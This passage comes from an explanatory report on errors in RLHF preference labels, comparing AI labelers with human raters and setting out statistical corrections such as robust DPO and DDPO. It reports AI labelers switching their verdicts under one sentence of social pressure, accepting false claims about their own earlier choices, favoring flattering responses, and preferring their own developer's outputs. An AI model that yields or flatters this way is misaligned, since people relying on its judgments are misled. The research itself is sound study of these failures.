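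The effect can be worse if the responses aren't shuffled. The standard way of loading RewardBench for this kind of test puts the better response first in every pair, so a labeler that always picked the first response would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomized the order to avoid this. In training data, a fixed order could teach the reward model to prefer whatever kind of response is usually listed first.

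Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, weakens labels that depend on position. Suppose the labeler gives the numbered list from the earlier example a probability of 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the label still favors the list, but less strongly. If the labeler had judged by position alone and given the list 90% and then 10%, the average would be 50%. The reward model would then be trained to treat the two responses as equally good, which reflects the labeler's judgment of them better than a confident choice based on position.

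If a labeler returns only a verdict, the project can use a simpler version. It keeps the label when the labeler picks the same response in both orders, and records a tie or discards the pair when the verdicts conflict. With Qwen 3 8B, more than a third of JudgeBench pairs would be tied or discarded, and the remaining pairs would probably be easier than average. Both versions double the number of runs, and neither corrects a preference that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for longer answers.

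### Misreporting a labeler's earlier choice

A labeler may also be shown its earlier choice later, for example when asked to explain it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if that choice had been switched. The experiment adapts research on choice blindness, in which psychologists secretly swap what a person chose and then ask the person to explain the choice.

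Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For some pairs, they then explained their choice on a separate page that showed only the response they had selected. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it as the better one. Participants had no label to identify the response and couldn't see the two responses side by side.

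Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 detected none of their four swaps. One participant had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response for its specific and accurate information, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

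The 91% figure overstates how often people adopted the switched choice. Wu had AI models classify the written explanations and checked the results by hand. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped-in response. Another 34.5% drew on the response the participant had originally picked, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Nine participants who had not objected to any swaps at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some people evidently noticed something wrong and carried on, perhaps because they assumed the website had made a mistake or because they wanted to finish.

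The experiment doesn't measure repeatability either. No rater chose between the original pair a second time, and Wu leaves the stability of repeated preferences to future work. In ordinary labeling, the project records a choice as soon as the rater makes it, so failing to notice a later swap would not change the label. The results do suggest that raters held many of their preferences weakly, and that a fluent written explanation is poor evidence that a rater had a firm reason for choosing.

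Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many pairs may have been too similar to judge reliably, or some participants may not have read them carefully. Either would make a swap easier to miss.

### AI labelers under misattribution and pressure

Wu ran a related test on fifteen AI models, using 200 pairs of responses and a temperature of 0. Each model first chose a response and explained why. In the misattribution test, the next message calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim on at most 1.5% of pairs. The other six accepted it on 4.1% to 33.0%.

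The models did much better than the people, but they had an easier task. They could check the false claim against their first answer and its explanation, which were still in the conversation, while the human participants had only their memory. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had first given their choice without an explanation.

This raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim from 1.5% to 51.7%. But the rise was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen models, and in one model the rate fell. Six models still rejected the false claim almost every time. Wu's broad conclusion that AI labelers rely on shallow text matching therefore fits some of the models much better than others.

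Social pressure had a larger effect. In this test, the second message correctly identified the model's choice, then said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median model switched on 91.4% of pairs. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim about their choice.

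A model that nearly always gives the same verdict to an identical prompt can reverse it after one sentence of disagreement. Most preference labeling avoids this problem by starting a new conversation for each pair and recording the first answer. The problem could still matter when a prompt reveals what the developer or another rater thinks, or when a project asks an AI labeler to review a label that someone has challenged. Wu did not put human raters under the same pressure, so the study can't show whether people would change their answers less often.

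Wu also reports that models accepted false claims more readily when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it differed from the human label in the dataset. A model can be confident and still disagree with a person, so this measures disagreement with the human label more directly than uncertainty.

### High repeatability with low human agreement

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured repeatability and agreement with people on the same 300 answers. A version of GPT-2, a small and very old model, generated them from 100 questions on subjects ranging from facts to writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, then scored every answer three times using the same written criteria.

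| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more repeatable of the two models, but its scores were further from the human scores. Disagreement among the human raters can't account for much of the difference, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers, perhaps because GPT-2 is weak and completely failed answers are easy to recognize. Tiwari does not give the temperature setting, so the models may have been repeatable only because sampling was off.

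These results concern individual scores, and some of the errors would not affect preference labels. If Llama scored every answer 23 points too high, it would still rank any two answers correctly. The low correlation with human scores matters more, because it affects how answers are ranked. Llama's correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics, where its scores contained almost no information about which answers people thought were better, however reliably it repeated them.

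## Which mistakes AI labelers and human raters share, and which they do not

Replacing human raters with an AI model usually changes both the systematic and the random errors in the labels. AI labelers and human raters share some biases, including a strong preference for lists, but differ on others, such as how harshly they judge refusals. Most studies measure these differences against people's choices, which aren't always right.

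*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measured random error and bias separately in a small case study of paper reviews for ICLR, an AI conference. The researchers estimated how people, a GPT model and a Llama model weighed a paper's soundness, contribution and presentation. The GPT model's judgments were about a quarter as noisy as people's, while the Llama model's were about equally noisy. The GPT model's preferences were also closer to people's than the Llama model's were, but still differed. People gave each step up in presentation about the same weight, whereas the GPT model gave each further step less weight when the paper's other scores were 2 and more when they were 3. The researchers consider the case study too limited for firm conclusions.

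### Changing one feature at a time

Longer responses often contain more information, so a labeler that prefers them may be responding to the content rather than the length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects by changing one feature of a response and keeping the rest roughly the same. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature.

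1. GPT-4o answered each question.
2. A language model rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases.
3. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version to produce a new plain one. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.
4. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority choice.
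5. Four reward models judged the same pairs, as did three AI labelers: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Across the five features, the models picked the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, a rate called skew. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, a rate called miscalibration. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36).

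The way the study counts ties probably widens the gap. People could call a pair a tie, which counted as not preferring the exaggerated version, but a reward model nearly always scores one response higher. If people called a fifth of pairs ties and split evenly on the rest, their skew would be 40%, compared with 50% for a reward model with no preference.

### Length, lists and jargon

The clearest preference that AI labelers and human raters share is for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models picked the list version 89.5% of the time. The reward models picked it about as often as people did, and disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. This preference may not be a mistake, since lists can be easier to read.

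On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while random choices would have disagreed on about half. The AI labelers disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. Models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, although the rewriting was meant to add only words, not substance.

People also favor longer responses when they compare ordinary ones. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of responses that users had already judged on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's length raised its chance of winning by 10.8 percentage points with users, 5.8 with GPT-4o and 13.5 with Llama.

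The two results are compatible, because longer Chatbot Arena responses may contain more useful information, while the rewritten ones mostly contained padding. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people's ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. People seem to favor length in ordinary responses more than some AI labelers do, but they are better at discounting padding.

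Newer models can still differ sharply from people on length and style. Many earlier comparisons, including *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Chen and colleagues (2024), tested factors that researchers chose in advance. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring differences between paired responses. A language model described each difference, and the researchers tested the descriptions on further pairs.

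In one test on answers from Reddit's academic and legal advice forums, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so the disagreement was systematic. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favored long, formal answers, while users tended to prefer short, informal ones. Reddit users may reward an answer for reasons a paid rater would ignore, such as humor, so the gap could be smaller when paid raters label preferences.

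### Flattery of the user's view

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether labelers favor flattery by using questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The AI labelers did worse than people, picking the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

The reward models picked the flattering response somewhat less often than people did, and they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. If people pick the flattering response half the time, a labeler choosing at random will disagree with them on 50% of pairs. Two labelers can therefore choose flattery at similar rates but make different mistakes.

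The test probably understates how much flattery affects people, because the raters were reading praise for someone else's opinion. A user whose own view is praised may be less critical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

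### Confident tone and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors from people. They gave several language models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses and to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses themselves.

| Tone of response | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
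|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers found only about 9% of the errors in confident responses, compared with about 57% in cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

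Other crowdworkers rated overall quality, and a factual error lowered their ratings much less than a refusal did. Confidence and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, although this may be partly because good responses seem more confident.

The evidence that confidence misleads AI labelers is less direct than the evidence for human raters. Pasch cites 2024 research in which AI judges tended to favor confidently worded responses. The 2026 study by Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. A response can be concrete without sounding overconfident, so this doesn't show that confidence misleads the models more than it misleads people.

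AI labelers overlook factual errors too, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found in tests on summaries. In ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo penalized severe errors more than users did. But that comparison favors the model, because GPT-4 Turbo also identified the errors, so any it couldn't recognize were left out.

### Refusals

Pasch used an automatic classifier to find refusals in the Chatbot Arena responses. An ethical refusal cites harm or safety, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current news.

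| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: win / loss / tie | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Ethical refusals: share won, excluding ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: win / loss / tie | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |
| Technical refusals: share won, excluding ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-4o chose ethical refusals nearly four times as often as users did. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o declared fewer ties, but with ties excluded, it still chose ethical refusals 38% of the time, compared with 14% for users. Technical refusals did about equally well with users and both models, so the gap does not come from the models rating all unhelpful responses higher.

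Users penalized ethical refusals more than the AI judges did, even after Pasch adjusted for length and other differences. An ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. Pasch suggests that safety training teaches models to treat refusals as responsible behavior.

Pasch does not say whether the users or the models are right. Chatbot Arena users judge responses to their own requests, so they have a reason to dislike refusals. Paid raters may judge differently if their instructions stress harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues suspected of their own crowdworkers.

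Newer models still judge refusals more favorably than people do, though the difference varies by model. Wedgwood and colleagues examined 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences and estimated how much each feature of a response changed its win rate, holding length and other features constant. The effect of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing was about six points less favorable when GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses than when people did. For potentially sensitive requests, the gap was about four points with Claude and smaller with the other two models. These figures use a different measure and different prompts from Pasch's, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed since GPT-4o.

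### AI labelers' preference for AI text

Researchers have studied whether AI models favor their own text since at least *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists this preference among the biases of AI judges, under the name self-enhancement bias. Since a model may often pick its own responses because they are better, researchers can't tell whether it is biased without knowing how often people pick the same responses.

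Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models at a rate 12 points higher than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 picked the OpenAI response and people didn't, the responses also differed in how they handled an inappropriate or harmful request. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a policy on refusals that GPT-5.1 shares with OpenAI's other models, rather than recognition of OpenAI's style.

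How often people prefer AI writing to human writing varies with the task. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants chose between human and AI texts without knowing which was which. They picked GPT-3.5's product descriptions 29% of the time and GPT-4's 28% of the time. For abstracts of scientific papers, the figures were 46% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for GPT-4. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), people preferred the AI-written reply in 66% of trials. In preference labeling, both responses usually come from AI models, so a general bias toward AI text would have little effect, and a bias toward one developer's models matters more.

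A related problem, preference leakage, arises when the judge is the same model that supplied the training data, or a closely related one. The trained model has learned some of the supplier's style, and the judge may reward that style as if it were quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a case where this could happen. GPT-4o contributed responses for the supervised fine-tuning of Tulu 3, an open family of models, and also supplied preference ratings for a later stage of training. A developer who then used GPT-4o to calculate Tulu 3's win rate would have trouble telling whether Tulu 3's responses had become better or just more like GPT-4o's.

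### Why copies of one labeler share all their errors

A majority vote among labelers removes errors only if the labelers make them on different pairs. Suppose each labeler is wrong on 20% of pairs. Three identical copies of an AI labeler would be wrong on the same pairs, so their majority would be wrong on 20%. The majority of three people who made mistakes independently would be wrong on about 10%. If half of each person's mistakes were shared by all three, the majority would be wrong on about 13%.

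Voting among copies of the same model can remove the variation that random sampling adds, but every copy is equally likely to pick a given response. If the model usually favors the padded response in a pair, most copies will pick it.

A pool of people has more variety, because people differ in knowledge, taste and how carefully they read, but they still share some errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, several crowdworkers checked each response and the researchers used the most common answer, yet most factual errors in confident responses went unmarked. Voting may have made this worse, because if one careful worker finds an error and three others miss it, the majority vote leaves it unmarked.

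Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions could also give human raters a shared bias. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for instance from repeatedly reading distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Raters employed by the same contractor may work under similar conditions, so their preferences could shift together.

The paper gives an example of how large the effect could be. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of picking the validating response by 15 points, the overall chance rises by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would leave the 3-point shift in place. Similarity among raters also reduces how much independent information they provide:

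$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of raters, each giving one label, $n$ is the size of each group working under shared conditions, and $\rho$ measures how similar the labels are within a group. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and $\rho$ is 0.1, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. A thousand identical copies of an AI labeler form one group of 1,000 with a $\rho$ of 1, so their labels carry as much information as one rater's.

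These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't measure any rater's state or labels. Most of their evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They say that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited and that nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among RLHF raters. Their planned pilot would test whether they can reliably detect the predicted emotional style in models' responses, but not whether raters' working conditions cause it. They describe a plausible way for human raters to come to share errors, but there is no evidence yet of how often this happens.

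Combining AI labelers from different developers should reduce some biases. Of the three models in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored responses that took a personal stance without mentioning AI limitations, so the other two could outvote it. But all three preferred concrete structures to flexibility and uncertainty, while people preferred the reverse, so a vote among the models would not remove that difference.

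### How AI labelers may inherit human biases

Many AI models learn from human preferences before they become labelers. If raters often choose responses with lists, a model may learn to treat lists as a sign of quality, even where a list adds nothing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four of their reward models, and treated its labels as human choices. Raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models' strong preference for jargon may therefore have grown from a slight preference in the labels.

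The researchers then trained the reward models on new examples in which a response with an exaggerated feature lost to an ordinary one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had not picked lists or flattery more often than people did, so the training overcorrected.

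The experiment shows that new labels can change these biases but doesn't prove that the original labels caused them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had no access to the preference data behind GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, so their evidence about training labels applies only to the reward models.

Some biases may come from pretraining rather than from preference labels. Most open models from 2023 had similar preferences before and after post-training, although post-training made them express those preferences more strongly. People wrote most pretraining text, so a model could pick up human tastes from it without any preference labels. Removing biased labels from post-training might then leave much of the bias in place.

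## What theory predicts about random and systematic label errors

Researchers can use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how random and systematic label errors each affect training. Random errors shrink the score gaps a reward model learns, while training the policy magnifies the effects of systematic errors.

### How random flips change the learned scores

In the simplest model of random error, every label has the same chance of being flipped, called the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model to study direct preference optimization.

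Suppose a labeler prefers response A to response B with probability $p$, and the flip rate is $e$. The recorded label favors A if the labeler preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the labeler preferred B and a flip reversed the label. The observed probability is therefore

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

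When the flip rate is below one half, the response with more true support still leads, but by a smaller margin. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels contain no information.

If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.25, the observed probability is 0.70. The score gap in the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

Flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a 25% flip rate, the gap for a true preference of 60% falls by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20. The gap for a true preference of 99% falls by more than three quarters, from 4.60 to 1.07. However much better A is, labelers will appear to prefer it at most 75% of the time, so the measured gap can't exceed 1.10.

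Because of this uneven shrinkage, no set of scores fits the flipped labels exactly. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. If 25% of labels are flipped, the labels imply a score gap of 0.85 for each pair, which should put A ahead of C by about 1.69. But the flipped labels for A and C imply a gap of only 1.07. The reward model can only approximate these gaps, but it will still rank the three correctly if labelers compare each pair equally often.

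### How many more labels the flips require

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance that the majority of $n$ independent labels favors the wrong response:

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le \exp\left(-2n\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

To keep this chance below 1% when $p$ is 0.9, the bound requires 15 labels without flips and 58 with a flip rate $e$ of 25%, which is about four times as many, or $1/(1-2e)^2$. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of labels needed. An exact calculation gives 5 without flips and 31 with them, so the increase in this example is closer to sixfold.

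Projects rarely collect that many labels on one pair, but a model can pool information from similar pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same factor for a corrected version of DPO. Under their bound, it takes about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%. This guarantee relies on simplifying assumptions about the policy, so the number of labels a real project needs could differ.

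### When a smaller gap matters

Extra labels make the estimate more precise, but they don't restore the original gap. This affects the policy because the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same while the reward for moving shrinks. For the training objective in the first section, the ideal policy is

$$p_{\text{policy}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

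If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the ideal policy picks A over B 90% of the time with clean labels and 70% with flipped ones. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.39 restores the 90% rate but also makes the policy respond more strongly to every other mistake in the reward model.

Some uses of a reward model, such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, depend only on the order of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that preserving the order is enough for this kind of optimization. They also prove that a model that agrees closely with noisy labels will usually order responses correctly, but the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. If more than 15% of the labels are wrong, even a model that always picked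 the better response would fail that condition.

### Errors that depend on how close the responses are

A constant flip rate is unrealistic, because a labeler is more likely to make a mistake when two responses are similar in quality. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises with the true gap in quality, $\Delta$. In one version,

$$P(\text{correct label}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k\Delta)}$$

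where $k$ is the labeler's ability. A labeler with a $k$ of zero is guessing, and a very high $k$ gives almost perfect labels.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with every gap multiplied by $k$. Halving a labeler's ability halves every learned gap, and halving $\beta$ exactly compensates. These errors therefore harm the learned scores less than uniform flips, which limit how large the gaps can get.

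The share of correct labels then depends on the responses as well as the labeler. Sun and colleagues worked out an example in which the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. When the labeler's ability multiplied by the standard deviation of quality is 1, about 67.5% of labels are correct. The share rises to 77.8% when the product is 2 and to 84.3% when it is about 3.2. A project can get more accurate labels by finding better labelers or by choosing responses that vary more in quality.

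Sun and colleagues also suggest comparing responses to different prompts, since these usually differ more in quality. They prove that this raises the average share of correct labels under certain assumptions, including that labelers can compare responses across prompts as well as within a single prompt. That may not hold if a labeler has to compare the quality of a recipe with that of an explanation of a tax form.

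It takes many labels to identify the better of two responses when they are nearly tied in quality. If each label has a 55% chance of being correct, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a less than 1% chance of a wrong majority only with more than 900 labels. But choosing the wrong response does little harm, because the two are almost equally good. Two labelers who each get 25% of pairs wrong could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether their errors fall on near-ties or on clear cases.

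### A systematic error as a bonus

A simple way to model systematic error is to add a bonus to the labeler's score for some feature of the response:

$$r_{\text{labeler}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the response's true quality, $f$ is the amount of the feature it contains, and $b$ is the size of the bonus. The feature could be padding, a confident tone or another measured source of bias. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a bonus of this form to create biased labels for a synthetic test.

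Suppose a padded response is worse than a plain one by 0.5, but the labeler gives padding a bonus of 1. The padded response then has a net advantage of 0.5, and the labeler picks it 62% of the time. Without the bonus, the labeler would pick it only 38% of the time.

More labels make the estimate of 62% more precise. The observed share will typically be within about 5 points of 62% with 100 labels and within about half a point with 10,000. The majority wrongly favors the padded response in about 99% of samples of 100 labels and in almost every sample of 10,000.

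Optimization then increases how often the feature appears. Suppose the starting model pads 20% of its responses, and responses differ in no other way. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the share of padded responses rises to 29% when $\beta$ is 1, 40% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 97% when $\beta$ is 0.1. In this simple case of over-optimization, the average reward model score rises each time while average true quality falls.

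### How the two kinds of error interact

Random flips shrink the gap due to the bonus as well as the gaps due to real quality. If 25% of the labels in the padding example are flipped at random, the padded response's observed win rate falls from 62% to 56%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy then pads 29% of its responses instead of 40%. Removing the random error would raise that share back to 40%. A more consistent labeler with the same bias can therefore produce a worse policy, unless the developer also adjusts the penalty.

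Random error can also act like a small systematic error when labels are scarce. Suppose labelers are indifferent to a feature, and the dataset has 100 otherwise equal pairs in which only one response contains it. By chance, the feature will typically win between 45% and 55% of the time, which gives it a bonus or penalty of up to about 0.2. Training will shift the policy as if this were a real preference. With 10,000 such pairs, the chance effect shrinks to about 0.02, whereas a true bonus would stay the same size.

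### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can adjust the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let $L_{\text{label}}$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and $L_{\text{reverse}}$ the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO uses

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)L_{\text{label}} - e\,L_{\text{reverse}}}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 25%, the robust loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss for its opposite. In the first section's example, where the model gave the preferred response a probability of 88%, the ordinary loss was 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the reversed one. The corresponding robust losses are −0.87 and 3.13. Since three quarters of the labels are correct, the average robust loss is 0.13, the same as with clean labels.

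The correction removes the distortion but quadruples the variance, because the two possible losses are now 4 apart instead of 2. This is why the corrected labels still contain less information than clean ones.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights of $1-e$ and $e$ instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less confident in every label, but it shrinks the gap further. In the earlier example, a true preference of 90% becomes 70% after the flips and 60% after the conservative correction.

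Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the source of true scores and reversed each label with 40% probability. The average score was 0.88 out of 1 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they instead trained a reward model and then used PPO, the corrected loss raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

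The flips in this test exactly matched the correction's assumptions. In real data, the flip rate is hard to determine because an observed preference of 70% could be a true preference of 90% with 25% of labels flipped, or a true preference of 70% with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Repeated labels from the same raters would also help to estimate the rate.

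The correction can also go wrong if errors cluster on close pairs. If developers assume a flip rate of 25% but labelers agree on 90% of the clear cases, the robust loss keeps falling however large the score gap on those cases grows. The method also doesn't remove a labeler's bonus for padding, so in the padding example it would restore the biased preference of 62%, not the unbiased 38%.

### Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

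To remove a systematic error, developers need some labels that don't share it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large set of AI labels with a smaller set of pairs that have both AI and human labels. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), uses

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, small set}} - L_{\text{human, small set}}\right)$$

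The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If the responses in the small set come from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble those in the large set.

The same calculation works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI labeler picks the longer response on 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, it also picks the longer response 70% of the time, but people pick it 60% of the time. Subtracting this 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

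The benefit depends on how often people and the AI labeler disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points from the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error is about 2.2 points either way, so the AI labels add nothing. Many of the human-AI disagreement rates in earlier sections were 25% or higher. Xia and colleagues' bound for DDPO also improves as disagreement falls.

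In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, called the result AI labels, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. These tests measure recovery from random error more than from systematic error. In another test, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger Qwen model supplied labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62.4% of pairs.

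| Task | Source of label errors | Starting model | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Small Qwen model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

At a temperature of 0.1, DDPO recovered most of the win rate lost to random label flips and about 60% of the win rate lost when a real model made the errors. Xia and colleagues didn't compare DDPO with a policy trained only on the pairs with correct labels, so the results don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

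They also developed debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which estimates preference probabilities directly instead of assuming the Bradley-Terry model. When a larger Qwen model supplied the AI labels and an OpenAI model stood in for the human labelers, DIPO raised the win rate on summaries from 77.6% to 79.0% at a temperature of 0.1. Giving the human labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%. But at a temperature of 1, a simpler method without the correction beat both versions.

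### When a partial correction is better

A full correction for bias can add more random error than the bias it removes. Frankel and colleagues show that methods that remove all the bias have a minimum variance. This minimum depends on the number of human labels, and adding AI labels can't lower it.

Their method, ABC-Align, therefore applies only part of the correction when human labels are scarce. With a very large number of AI labels, the ideal fraction of the correction is

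$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the bias that the AI labels add to each training update, $n$ is the number of human labels in the update, and $S$ is the variation in the human signal that the AI labels can't account for. If $B^2$ is 1, $S$ is 100 and $n$ is 50, applying a third of the correction gives the lowest average squared error, 0.67, compared with 1 for no correction and 2 for a full one. With 500 human labels, the best fraction rises to 83%.

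A partial correction leaves some systematic error. Squared error counts bias and random variation equally, but over many updates random variation partly cancels out, while bias keeps pushing the model the same way. Frankel and colleagues recognize this problem and propose a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias.

The test of ABC-Align used reward models trained on Skywork preference data, with human labels on 5% of the pairs and AI labels on the rest. The AI labelers were other reward models of varying quality. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

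| AI labeler's agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained scoring layer) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but the last row is hard to explain. A labeler that agrees with people only half the time provides almost no information about their preferences, yet using it raised accuracy by 5 points. ABC-Align was also more accurate with the labeler that agreed on 74% of pairs than with the one that agreed on 82%. Some of the gain may come from a side effect of the method, such as less overfitting, rather than from better use of the AI labels.

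Both research teams treat human labels as the truth, so their methods can remove biases that only the AI labeler has, but not biases it shares with people.

### Yudkowsky's argument about human raters

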